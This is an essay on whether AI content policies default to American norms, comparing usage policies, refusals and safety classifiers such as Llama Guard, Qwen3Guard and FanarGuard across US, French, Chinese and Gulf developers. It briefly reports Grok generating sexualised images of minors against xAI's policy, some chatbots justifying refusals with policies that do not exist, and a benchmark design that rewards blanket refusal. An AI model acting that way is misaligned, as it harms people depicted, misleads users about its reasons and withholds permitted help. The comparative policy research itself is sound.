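# Do AI Content Policies Default to American Norms? Evidence from Chinese, European, Indian and Gulf Developers

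## The American-default claim and how models from elsewhere test it

AI content policies are the rules that determine which requests a chatbot or an image generator will decline. Developers publish some of these rules in a usage policy, a document telling people what they may not do with the models, and build others into the models and the software around them. When a request is declined, the user sees a refusal, which may be in the model's own words, a canned message or a block. Many of the best-known systems come from US companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and critics say that the rules these companies apply worldwide are American norms presented as universal ones. Some critics go further and make the American-default claim, which holds that US legal, corporate or public norms are the unstated standard even for developers outside the United States.

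Models built outside the United States make the claim testable. Mistral AI in France, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and state-backed projects in India and the Gulf are all subject to laws that differ from American law. If their models refuse the same requests as American models, local law is probably not the only reason.

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, read the terms of eight large developers in mid-2025 and found rules against hate speech at all but xAI. But the wording often left room for interpretation. DeepSeek simply barred content that is "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar", and only Mistral gave a definite list of the groups it meant to protect.

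Holocaust denial shows why that decision matters. Denial is a crime in Germany and France but largely legal in the United States, a difference the First Amendment Encyclopedia traces to the constitutional guarantee of free expression. If a user asks a chatbot for an essay arguing that the gas chambers never existed, a developer in Paris can consult a statute, while one in San Francisco has none, so if its model declines, the company made that rule itself. A developer in any other country with no law on the subject must also write its own rule or borrow one, and the American-default claim concerns whose rule it borrows.

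### Where the claim comes from

The phrase "American accent" comes from *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022), a preprint about GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT. By March 2026 other works had cited it more than 240 times, according to the lead author's thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026). The team later re-examined its data and rewrote the study as *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026), which defines the accent as a moral framing that favours autonomy, individual rights, market logic and a libertarian outlook.

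In 2021 the researchers, who between them had ties to ten countries, chose laws, speeches and works of philosophy with clear values, often at odds with majority American opinion as measured by the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. They had GPT-3 summarise each text, six times if it was in English and ten to twelve times otherwise, then together read the summaries to see whether the values had changed. One text was a passage from an Australian firearms law, which treats gun possession as a privilege subject to public safety. One summary included a warning about confiscation and "the end of the right to self-defense", and a call for Australians to "contact your representatives". Translation cannot explain the shift, because source and summary were both in English, and the new framing looks like American gun politics.

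Other examples are less clearly American. GPT-3's summaries turned a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a case for immigration control and a feminist argument by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice, but training text from many countries could have led to either change. Summaries of United Nations and UNESCO documents kept the original values better. Johnson and colleagues present these cases as illustrations, so the study doesn't measure how often GPT-3 shifted towards American values. They infer the cause from training data that was over 93% English, but British, Indian and Australian writers also use English. The larger limit, for a question about refusals, is that they tested GPT-3 only on summaries and before OpenAI had given it much safety training. The study is decent evidence that values in training text can reach a model's output, but not evidence about which requests a model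 declines.

A separate argument does concern refusals. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) gave five image generators 161 prompts, mostly for realistic portraits of people who might face social stigma. The services censored about 24% of the 805 attempts. All five blocked every prompt containing the word "nude", including one for visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum. All but Midjourney blocked the prompts for a breastfeeding baby and a pole dancer, while none of the five blocked the prompt for a mafia boss.

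Riccio and colleagues argue that moderation carries the values of the society in which developers work. The providers are American, and Puritanism, they say, helped to shape American attitudes with its stress on sexual modesty and social conformity. So when a user in Lagos or Lisbon cannot get a picture of childbirth, the reason may be American ideas of modesty. They call this a form of "digital imperialism".

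Riccio and colleagues say only that a Puritan inheritance "could" be at work, and their audit counts blocks without testing what causes them. Their results also do not fit this explanation well. The most permissive service, Midjourney, and the most restrictive, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 as offered through Microsoft's Bing, both come from American companies, and a shared Puritan inheritance should have made them more alike. Stability AI, which supplied the other three models, has its headquarters in London, although the paper treats all the providers as American. Modesty is not peculiar to the United States either, and a Gulf developer that blocked the same nude would have its own reasons for doing so.

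### American law, American companies or American opinion

"American norms" can mean at least three things, and the claim stands or falls differently on each.

On the US-law reading, the default is what American law permits and forbids. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most speech, with lesser protection for a handful of categories, so a model that followed American speech law would write the Holocaust denial essay. But the amendment binds the government, and the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) notes that restrictions imposed by private entities usually do not raise a First Amendment issue. American companies have for years prohibited speech that the law permits, which already counts against this reading. Facebook banned Holocaust denial in 2020, and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum welcomed the ban in *Museum Applauds Facebook Decision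 on Holocaust Denial and Distortion*, saying that free speech "does not require any organization to host antisemitic speech".

Chatbot rules show the same gap. In a 2024 study of six chatbots, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt measured company policies against international human rights law and found the rules on hate speech and misinformation too broad. Because the First Amendment protects more speech than international human rights law does, these rules are even further from the American standard.

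A weaker version of the US-law reading holds up. American law does not list the content that companies must forbid, but it leaves them free to write their own list. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) recounts how, when Florida and Texas passed laws to stop social media platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, challengers went to court to defend the companies' own First Amendment rights. American law can also influence content policies through liability. In May 2025 a US judge let a wrongful death suit against the chatbot company Character.ai go ahead, rejecting its argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's messages, according to Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025). *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes general court protection for model output as likely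 but not certain. Such suits give a company good reason to be careful about self-harm, but American law gives it much less reason to decline an ugly political essay.

On the corporate-practice reading, the default is what US companies have chosen to forbid because of reputation, customers and internal culture. On this view, a refused nude reflects American office norms. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists working with GPT-4 and DALL-E 3, participants typically attributed conservative moderation to corporate ideas of what is "safe for work". Riccio and colleagues attribute much the same kind of block to Puritan modesty, and we cannot tell from the blocked picture which explanation is right.

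On the remaining reading, the public-values one, models absorb the moral outlook of the American public, mainly through training text. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) cites earlier studies to say that language models by default tend to align with the norms of the United States and of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, partly because those populations wrote so much of the internet. If Britain or the Netherlands fits about as well, "American" may be too narrow a name for the pattern. The values a model expresses in its answers also need not correspond to which requests it refuses.

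### Where a refusal can arise

A refusal can have several sources, and a comparison of countries easily credits the wrong one if it mixes them up. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that the methods used to make models safe also serve censors. They divide the technical controls into those applied to the data, those applied in later training, and those that run while the model is in use.

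In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection that developers have filtered, and it cannot easily discuss what they removed. The text can also influence a model in ways no developer chose. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models withheld information when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, and attribute this to state control over the text available in that script.

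**Post-training** is the later stage in which a model learns how to answer and what to decline. People rate sample answers, or the developer writes down principles and uses them to grade the model's drafts. The raters bring their own norms. Johnson and colleagues note that 74% of the raters for an early OpenAI dataset, meant to bring GPT-3 closer to human rights principles, were US citizens. American opinion and American company rules can both enter at this stage, which makes them hard to separate later.

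Chatbot operators usually place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's message. They can change these in minutes without retraining the model. After Elon Musk promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, xAI's chatbot, its tone shifted quickly, and Ball and Hackemann report that this was apparently done by editing the system prompt.

A **service filter** is software around a hosted model that can block a prompt before the model receives it, or an answer before the user does. It is not part of the weights, the trained parameters that some developers let anyone download. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), an audit of models against their self-described policies, the filter on Microsoft's Azure cloud service blocked the question "How do I hunt down a human?" before it reached OpenAI's o4-mini, and returned an error. The audit counts this as a refusal,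 which is fair to the user's experience, but the model itself did not refuse and might have answered through another host.

A published usage policy governs users, and the company can enforce it by suspending an account even when the model would comply with the request. The policy may differ from what the developer trained the model to do. In 2024, Midjourney's written guidelines prohibited even non-explicit nudity, yet Midjourney blocked the fewest prompts in the image audit.

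Outsiders can rarely tell which of these produced a given refusal. None of the eight developers that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues examined meaningfully disclosed its training data, and companies seldom reveal in detail what they tell their raters. Downloadable models help somewhat, since a researcher can run them without the developer's filter or system prompt.

### What each explanation predicts

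If American law were the default, a French or Indian model would decline roughly what US law forbids and write the rest, even where that broke the law in the developer's own country. If the default is American corporate practice, a non-US model should decline the same things as ChatGPT or Claude, including things that are legal in both countries. The match should be closest for developers who used American datasets, safety tools or model outputs, and refusals should change, with some delay, when American companies change their rules. If the default is American public values, American positions on guns, sex or religion should show up in ordinary answers as well as refusals, and fade as a developer trains on more local text.

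Four rival explanations need no American default at all.

A developer's content policy may simply reflect national law. China requires generated content to fit "socialist core values", and several European countries punish Holocaust denial.

Shared industry practice means the rules, datasets, tests and tools that developers in several countries use regardless of their national law. This rival explanation is the hardest to separate from the corporate-practice reading, because American companies may have produced much of the shared material. The two can be distinguished by whether a rule's content is especially American. A rule built on US legal categories would be, but a common rule against helping with bomb-making is not.

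International human rights standards could also produce agreement between developers' policies. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, allows limits on speech only if they are clearly set out, serve a recognised aim and are necessary for it. It also requires states to prohibit advocacy of hatred that amounts to incitement. Google, Anthropic and Meta have committed to human rights norms of this kind. But a hate-speech rule modelled on the treaty would be narrow and would state its aim. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that none of the seven developers with a hate-speech rule named the legitimate aim behind it. The treaty is therefore a poor explanation for the existing wording.

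Commercial incentives can also make content policies similar. Banks in Mumbai and Chicago both want chatbots that won't embarrass them, so two developers can arrive at the same cautious rule without either copying the other. If this explanation is right, refusals should vary with the product and its customers, perhaps more than with the developer's country.

Mistral's model would be expected to refuse to write the denial essay if it followed French law, American corporate practice or ordinary commercial caution. It would clearly be expected to write the essay only if it followed US law. Human rights law gives no simple answer, since the UN committee that interprets the Covenant rejects general bans on mistaken views of past events, but the treaty still covers incitement. A refusal would therefore be almost no evidence for or against American influence. Better tests are requests that are legal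 in the developer's country but that American companies decline, such as a reworking of a Modigliani nude.

| What a comparison finds | What it suggests | What confounds it |
|---|---|---|
| Law differs, refusals differ | National law shapes refusals | Training data, language, customers and the amount of safety training may differ too; the difference may lie in a service filter |
| Law differs, refusals match | A common standard, possibly American | Shared tools, human rights norms and separate commercial caution also produce matches; a company may apply one country's strict rule everywhere |
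| Law is the same, refusals differ | Companies choose for themselves | Model versions, system prompts and hosts vary; companies may read one vague law differently |

One country's strict rules can also confound the comparison. Ball and Hackemann argue that a provider may apply the most restrictive country's rules to all users because tuning a model for each region is costly and complicated. An American company with German customers might then decline to write the denial essay for a user in Ohio because of German law. Its refusal would match a French model's, but the influence would have run from Europe to America.

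Comparisons within one country are informative because they hold most of the law constant. All five American developers in the 2025 review operate under the same Constitution and among the same public, yet four had a rule against hate speech and xAI did not. Neither American law nor American opinion easily explains this difference. It also complicates the corporate-practice reading, because anyone who says that a model from Paris or Abu Dhabi follows American company rules has to specify which company's. They also have to specify the year, because refusal rates on controversial prompts had fallen since the think tank's similar exercise in 2024.

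## What developers' published rules forbid

Usage policies are the easiest evidence to collect on whether AI content policies default to American norms, because anyone can compare them. If American companies' rules were the standard everywhere, Mistral's and DeepSeek's policies should resemble those of the US developers, and the US developers' policies should at least resemble one another.

Six of the eight large developers set out their rules in one current document. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. xAI's rules now appear as SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August. DeepSeek's *Terms of Use* (2026) date from 27 March and Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) from 28 November 2025. The oldest is Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited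 Use Policy* (2024), last changed in December 2024.

Meta and Alibaba spread their rules over several documents. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers the downloadable Llama 4 models, and its chatbot has separate terms. Alibaba's general *Model Governance* page limits the Qwen models to "lawful, constructive purposes". Alibaba Cloud adds rules for particular services, such as an AI policy for customers in China who use business software from the US company Salesforce. The table counts a clause for Meta or Alibaba only if it appears in these documents or is reported in the 2025 review by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. The table also includes DeepSeek's older *User Agreement* of October 2023 for comparison.

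| How common | What users must do or avoid | Who has the clause | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | Obey the law | All eight | Only some specify whose law |
| Nearly all | Sexual exploitation of children | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXSI, Mistral AI, DeepSeek | Reporting channels differ |
| Nearly all | Promoting terrorism or violence | All eight | Alibaba's clause is in the Salesforce policy |
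| Most | Self-harm | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, SpaceXSI | SpaceXSI has only a ban on critical harm to human life, including the user's own |
| Most | Weapons | OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, SpaceXSI, Alibaba Cloud | SpaceXSI names only biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons |
| Most | Hate or discrimination | Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, DeepSeek; Meta and Alibaba in 2025 | OpenAI names only "hate-based violence" |
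| Most | Misinformation | Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, DeepSeek; Meta and Alibaba in 2025 | OpenAI bans deceit and fraud instead |
| Most | Election interference or deception | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI | Mistral and Google treat it as a kind of misinformation |
| Divided | Sexually explicit content about adults | Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek | OpenAI, Mistral and SpaceXSI ban only certain kinds |
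| US only | Political campaigning and lobbying | OpenAI | |
| US only | Picking out content for a government to censor | Anthropic | |
| US only | Training rival models on outputs | OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXSI | DeepSeek expressly allows it |
| France only | Denial of the Holocaust and other genocides | Mistral AI | |
| China only | Subverting state power or the socialist system | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek in 2023 | Absent from DeepSeek's 2026 English terms |

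Most of the clauses that nearly all developers share cover acts that are serious crimes in the United States, France and China, so they can't show whose norms are the standard. National differences appear in the reporting procedures. OpenAI and SpaceXSI report child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organization, while Mistral AI promises to tell "the relevant law enforcement authorities". Anthropic defines a child as anyone under 18 "regardless of jurisdiction", a rare case of a company openly putting its own standard above local law.

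Developers' rules on adult sexual content differ, but not by country. Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek forbid using their models to write an explicit short story about two fictional adults. OpenAI, Mistral and SpaceXSI do not forbid this, only narrower things such as intimate images of real people without their consent. Two of the three more permissive policies are American and one of the three stricter ones is Chinese, although Riccio and colleagues traced image blocks to American Puritanism.

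OpenAI forbids using its services for "weapons development, procurement, or use", including conventional weapons. Read literally, the rule covers a hunter in Texas asking which shotgun to buy, which is a legal purchase. A company following American law or opinion on guns would be unlikely to write so broad a rule, so corporate caution is a better explanation.

The American companies also differ on politics. OpenAI bans campaigning, so a volunteer may not use ChatGPT to write a leaflet for a school-board candidate. Anthropic allows an honest leaflet but prohibits fake statements from candidates, false claims about voting and attempts to keep people from the polls. DeepSeek has no election clause. China holds no competitive national elections, so such a clause would have been a fairly clear sign that DeepSeek had borrowed from foreign policies.

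### Whose law must users obey?

The duty to obey the law is the hardest clause to interpret, because it can bring in a country's whole body of speech law without mentioning speech. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force from January 2025, contained only a general instruction to comply with the law. SpaceXSI now prohibits generating content that is "illegal or prohibited under the applicable law in the relevant jurisdiction". Grok's users still face no rule against hate speech, but a user who asks Grok for an essay denying the Holocaust now breaks the company's policy in Berlin and not in Ohio.

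DeepSeek's clause is less clear about which country's laws users must follow. It forbids uses that violate "laws and regulations, regulatory policies" without naming a country, although mainland Chinese law governs the agreement itself. A user in Delhi who asks about the 1989 Tiananmen killings cannot tell whether Chinese speech law applies to the question. A count of hate or politics clauses will therefore miss whatever a policy forbids only by reference to the law.

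### How the rules fare against human rights law

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues collected their texts in May and June 2025. They tested the rules on hate speech and disinformation against the conditions that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights sets for limiting speech. They found the Covenant more practical than the First Amendment for a worldwide comparison, although it does not bind companies.

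Their legality test is whether users can work out what a rule forbids. For hate speech, they adapted four questions that a UN expert on free expression had suggested for internet companies. The questions are which groups a rule protects, what harm justifies it, what kind of content it restricts, and whether anyone, such as a journalist, is exempt.

Only Mistral passed the question on protected groups, with a closed list of eight characteristics. That pass was generous, because Mistral's separate terms of service had a looser list ending in "etc." Anthropic, Meta and Mistral earned credit for describing the kind of content they restrict. No developer passed either of the other two questions. Google allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, but the reviewers found the wording too loose to count. DeepSeek's ban on "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar" content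 failed every question, and its 2026 terms contain the same three words.

The disinformation rules were no better. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek at least partly explained what they meant by the term. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba banned disinformation without defining it, and xAI had no rule against it. None of the seven developers with a rule explained what harm the rule as a whole was meant to prevent.

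The legitimacy test requires a stated aim, and the disinformation rules failed it, as the hate-speech rules had. To pass the necessity test, a company had to show that it had considered ways to meet its aim without restricting speech, chosen the least intrusive one and checked that it worked. The four American companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, received credit on this test, while Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. They received it for statements outside their policies, mostly about reducing needless refusals. Meta, for instance, had reported that Llama 4 refused under 2% of prompts on debated topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. The national split therefore partly reflects how much companies publish about their refusals.

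The same caution applies to the overall ranking, which Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues based on 27 questions about topics including policies, training, openness and answers to prompts. The five American developers ranked highest. xAI scored 65% of the possible points, followed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta at 58% to 60%. Mistral scored 46%, DeepSeek 32% and Alibaba 22%.

The companies rank differently on their written rules alone. xAI scored 11 points out of 16 and Anthropic 7, while OpenAI, Google and Mistral scored 4, Meta and DeepSeek 3, and Alibaba 2. Mistral lost many of its points in other categories, scoring zero for a public commitment to free expression and zero for openness about training. The ranking therefore gives no reason to think that Mistral's written rules restrict speech more than those of most American companies. xAI's high score is also unsurprising, since it forbids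 so little.

OpenAI has since moved closer to xAI. In mid-2025 it had rules against hate speech and misinformation. Its current policy mentions neither, although it still bans harassment, defamation and deceit. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists only other changes, so this one probably came in October 2025, when the company merged its policies into one set.

This allows a small test of the corporate-practice reading. If that reading is right, developers elsewhere should follow when American companies change their rules. Mistral issued its current policy a month after OpenAI's merger and DeepSeek five months after, and both kept their rules on hate and false information. So far there is no sign that the change has spread, though a few months may be too short for that.

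### Copying, common legal advice or common risks

When two policies match, the wording alone rarely shows why. One company may have copied the other, both may have taken similar legal advice, or both may have faced the same risk.

Anthropic's hate rules now list race, ethnicity, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, caste and disability as protected traits. Mistral's rules list the same eight, with "nationality" in place of national origin. Mistral already listed all eight in mid-2025, when Anthropic's list lacked caste and disability and ended with "any other identifying trait". If either company copied the other, it was therefore the American company that copied the French one.

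Both companies may equally have taken the word "caste" from a third source, such as older social media rules, or included it with their Indian users in mind. Caste discrimination is chiefly a South Asian concern, so the word probably did not come from French or American law.

Some of the shared wording in American policies comes from Europe. According to Somantix Ledger, a newsletter on changes to companies' terms, Meta added six prohibitions from the European Union's AI Act to its global AI policy, including bans on social scoring and predictive policing. OpenAI and Anthropic have close equivalents. Both forbid systems that infer people's emotions except for medical or safety reasons, the same exception the Act makes, though OpenAI's ban covers only workplaces and schools. Anthropic also prohibits using biometric data to infer someone's trade union membership, which the Act lists and a San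 Francisco company would be unlikely to think of on its own.

These clauses apply to users in Ohio and Delhi as well as Paris, as one would expect from Ball and Hackemann's argument about strict rules. Mistral, an EU company, has no such clauses in its usage policy and instead tells users to comply with applicable laws.

DeepSeek's English terms are the best textual evidence for influence in the other direction. The 2023 agreement prohibited opposing the basic principles of the Chinese constitution, harming the honour of the state and promoting "feudal superstitions". The 2026 terms instead forbid bullying, trolling and "sexual chatbots", and require anyone imitating a celebrity to label the result "unofficial" or "parody". These rules are much closer to those of an English-language internet platform. DeepSeek may have borrowed from American companies or hired lawyers who know what foreign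 customers expect.

DeepSeek's 2023 agreement already banned discriminatory remarks, however, so the company did not need an American example for the idea of a hate rule. The agreement's list of protected groups included people of particular regions and occupations, which neither Anthropic nor Mistral mentions.

Distinctively American legal ideas are harder to find in non-US developers' rules. SpaceXSI protects a person's "right to publicity" and forbids portraying people "in a false light", both familiar terms in American privacy law. Neither term appears in Mistral's policy or DeepSeek's terms. If non-US policies were modeled on US law, they would probably include phrases like these.

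Some organisations outside the eight developers say openly that they copied policy language. The *Bode Acceptable Use Policy* covers a Portuguese-language model, and its developers explain that they adopted Meta's policy because the model is built on Meta's Llama 2. The opening reproduces Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* almost word for word, with the model's name changed. JetBrains, which makes programming software, tells users of its AI service in mainland China that it took some of the policy's language from the companies that supply its models. In both cases policy language came from a model's supplier, so a developer that builds on an American model can end up with American rules without having thought much about them. This explanation is less convincing for Mistral or DeepSeek, which train their own models.

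### From a written rule to a refusal

Usage policies are addressed to users, so OpenAI and Anthropic have separate documents for their models. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and Anthropic uses its constitution, a statement of principles, in training Claude.

The first version of Claude's constitution, from May 2023, drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on the terms of service of Apple, another American company. The January 2026 version mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. Both companies now leave a good deal to the model's judgment, so it is difficult to predict a particular refusal from either document.

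Models also break their developers' rules. Around New Year 2026, Grok produced sexualised images of minors in apparent violation of xAI's policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026). Two weeks later, xAI blocked Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, as Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports. By August, xAI had responded to widespread criticism by adding a specific ban on "undressing or nudifying real persons" to its written policy.

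A refusal does not show that the user broke a rule, either. Anthropic warns that its automatic safeguards may block requests that its policy allows. The model's own explanation can also be unreliable. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested models from five developers for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Some declined to criticise Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote critical flyers about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board found no sign that such policies existed.

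A usage policy often covers only the developer's own service, not downloaded models. Mistral, for example, excludes its open models from its policy. Meta, by contrast, applies the Llama 4 policy to anyone who uses the model, and xAI allows commercial use of the downloadable Grok 2 only by those who follow its usage policy. A licence condition like this gives the company grounds for a legal complaint, but it doesn't make the downloaded model refuse requests.

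Developers also keep a lot of discretion. OpenAI can exempt approved partners from some of its restrictions, and Anthropic can write different terms for government customers. For ordinary users, by contrast, broad wording may forbid more than the company enforces. DeepSeek bans content that may "embarrass or upset another", which would cover almost any satirical poem about a mayor. No one can tell from the terms alone whether DeepSeek intends its models to write such a poem or decline.

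## Shared hazard lists and safety classifiers

Usage policies are too imprecise for a model to apply directly, so many developers start from a hazard taxonomy, a list of categories of forbidden or risky content. They pair it with a safety classifier, a second model that uses the list to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Anyone can reuse published taxonomies and classifiers, so models from two companies with quite different usage policies can decline the same requests. If the popular lists are American, American norms could spread this way without appearing in any usage policy.

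### From a category to a blocked answer

Meta's first Llama Guard classifier, described in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), began with six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and other criminal planning. Each category had a guideline defining where acceptable content ends. The guideline matters more than the category's name because people disagree about what counts as hate, even though nearly everyone agrees that a list should include it.

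They then took nearly 14,000 prompts from data Anthropic had collected on harmful requests, and had one of Meta's Llama models answer them. Meta's in-house red team, which normally attacks models to find weaknesses, labelled every prompt and answer. They trained a small Llama model on three quarters of the examples. This classifier takes the list of categories and the conversation, and outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" with a code for the category.

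For some training examples, the researchers removed the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe". This taught the classifier to apply only the categories it is given, so a developer who disagrees with one can delete or rewrite it.

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* defines Llama Guard 4's hate category as content that is hateful towards people because of traits such as ethnicity or religion, or that perpetuates negative stereotypes. The definition doesn't mention Holocaust denial, so the people labelling examples must decide whether an essay is hateful if it treats the genocide as an invention but never insults Jews. If they usually decide it is, the classifier will probably learn to label such essays "unsafe" and give the code for hate.

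The developer can then delete the essay from the training data for its next model, use the verdict as a penalty in post-training, or put the classifier in a service filter that blocks the essay before the user sees it. Alibaba's Qwen team used its own classifier, Qwen3Guard, to penalize a model in post-training and found that the model became much safer and stayed helpful.

Testers use classifiers too. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version of the safety test of the same name from MLCommons, a nonprofit industry association. The test puts 12,000 confidential prompts to a chatbot, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, and a panel of classifiers determines which answers violate the standard. The chatbot's grade depends mainly on how its share of violating answers compares with that of the best small open-weight models.

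Every prompt is meant to elicit a hazardous answer, and only violating answers lower the grade, so a chatbot that refused every prompt would get the top grade. The designers also tuned the panel to miss as few violations as possible, which leads to more false alarms. Developers in any country who train for a good grade therefore have a reason to make their models more cautious than the list requires.

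### Five lists compared

The table compares AILuminate's hazards with the categories of four classifiers. Mistral lists nine categories for an earlier version of its moderation service, which customers can attach to a model. The version that replaced it has updated categories called Dangerous, Criminal and Jailbreaking (trying to talk a model out of its rules), according to Mistral's documentation. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also lists nine categories. FanarGuard, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, instead gives each answer two scores, one for harmlessness and one for fit with Arab culture (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025).

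| Content | AILuminate | Llama Guard 4 | Mistral | Qwen3Guard | FanarGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and other crime | Three categories | Three categories | Violence and Threats; Dangerous; Criminal | Violent; Non-violent Illegal Acts | Harmlessness score |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Own category | Own category | No separate category | Part of Violent | No separate category |
| Sexual abuse of children | Own category | Own category | No separate category | No separate category | No separate category |
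| Adult sexual content | Own category, optional | Own category | Own category | Own category | No separate category |
| Suicide and self-harm | Own category | Own category | Own category | Own category | Harmlessness score |
| Hate | Own category | Own category | Own category | Part of Unethical Acts | Harmlessness score |
| Private data | Own category | Own category | Own category | Own category | No separate category |
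| Medical, legal and financial advice | One category; a disclaimer is enough | One category | Three categories | None | None |
| Defamation | Own category | Own category | None | Part of Unethical Acts | None |
| Intellectual property | Own category | Own category | None | Copyright only | None |
| Elections | Part of Specialized Advice | Own category | None | None | None |
| Politically sensitive topics | None | None | None | Own category | Part of the cultural score |
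| Religion, family and custom | None | None | None | None | Cultural score |

Twelve of the 14 categories in Meta's Llama Guard 4 match the 12 hazards in MLCommons' AILuminate, and the other two cover elections and the abuse of tools that run code. NVIDIA, which hosts the classifier, explains that Meta based the categories on the MLCommons taxonomy. AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) reports that MLCommons also used Llama Guard to judge the answers in its trial test that year. Because the lists are not independent, their agreement is weak evidence of a wider consensus.

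Mistral's and Alibaba's categories cover many of the same hazards but group them differently. Three of Mistral's nine older categories cover health, money and law, where the company is concerned about unqualified advice. None of the nine deals specifically with genocide denial, although Mistral's usage policy forbids it. A Mistral customer who wants to block the denial essay has to rely on the classifier to treat it as hate.

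The essay could also pass AILuminate, whose hate category covers answers that "demean or dehumanize" people because of sensitive personal characteristics. A calmly worded essay might not qualify, and raters tend to treat truly ambiguous answers as harmless. Alibaba's political category fits the essay best. It covers demonstrably false claims about historical events that could deceive the public or harm society, which, read literally, describes this crime under French and German law better than the French company's category does.

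### Alibaba's political category

The category "Politically Sensitive Topics" has no counterpart in the lists from MLCommons, Meta or Mistral. Its written definition is fairly narrow. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* limits it to deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures, so it would not cover a truthful answer about the 1989 Tiananmen killings. A European official worried about disinformation could have written much the same definition.

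In practice Qwen3Guard flags more than that. In *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a classifier adapted to Taiwan, Qwen3Guard flagged 21 harmless texts, 18 of which concerned politics. Many were general discussions of public figures. Its false alarm rate was 3.9%, against 0.2% for the Taiwanese classifier. The sample is small, and the Taiwanese team decided which texts were harmless. Still, the errors are concentrated in politics, a subject on which China and Taiwan disagree even though they share a written language.

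The way Alibaba labelled its data may explain some of this. The Qwen team gathered over 1.19 million examples, about 27% of them in Chinese and 22% in English. Several Qwen models voted on most of the labels, with a small human-labelled set as a reference. If those models had already been trained to treat Chinese politics cautiously, their labels could have carried that caution into the classifier without anyone writing it into the definition.

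Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content that some applications would accept and others would not. Developers can treat this content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The Taiwanese study used strict mode, so loose mode might have produced fewer false alarms.

To assign the third label, "controversial", Alibaba trained a stricter and a looser model on half the data, had them label the other half, and then swapped the halves. Examples that the two models classified differently got this label. It therefore covers cases near Alibaba's own dividing line. Alibaba did not ask people in different countries where they disagreed, so a text that its models confidently classify as unsafe is unsafe in both modes, even if most people in Taipei would accept it.

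*SingGuard* (2026) describes another classifier, which divides political content into five types. One, attacks on political figures, includes insults and "malicious caricature", so it could flag the satirical poem about a mayor. The same list groups protests with riots under incitement to unrest.

Researchers outside China have also adopted Alibaba's classifier, Qwen3Guard. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models, uses its largest version. An Arabic model's safety record can depend partly on what Alibaba considers unsafe, so American influence is not the only kind to look for.

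### A separate score for Arab culture

To choose topics, FanarGuard's designers first examined conversations in which users of Fanar, Qatar's Arabic chatbot, had marked an answer as out of line with Arab cultural norms, and sorted the complaints into themes. The final list includes polygamy, inheritance, halal food, apostasy, blasphemy laws and homosexuality. Its political topics, such as Islamic government and the role of religious leaders, mainly concern religion.

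The FanarGuard paper gives the example of a user asking whether eating frog meat is acceptable. A model might answer that frog is safe to eat and a delicacy. Most safety classifiers would accept this answer, but it conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies, so FanarGuard can score it high for harmlessness and low for culture. Both scores run from 1 to 5, and the developer sets the minimum acceptable score.

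The cultural training data contrasts Arab norms with Western ones. Fatehkia and colleagues had several models answer more than 22,000 questions under one of two instructions. One was to respect Arab and Middle Eastern traditions. The other, meant to produce the bad examples, was to reflect "contemporary Western liberal democratic values". It mentions individual rights, secular humanism and gender equality, which are not specifically American values.

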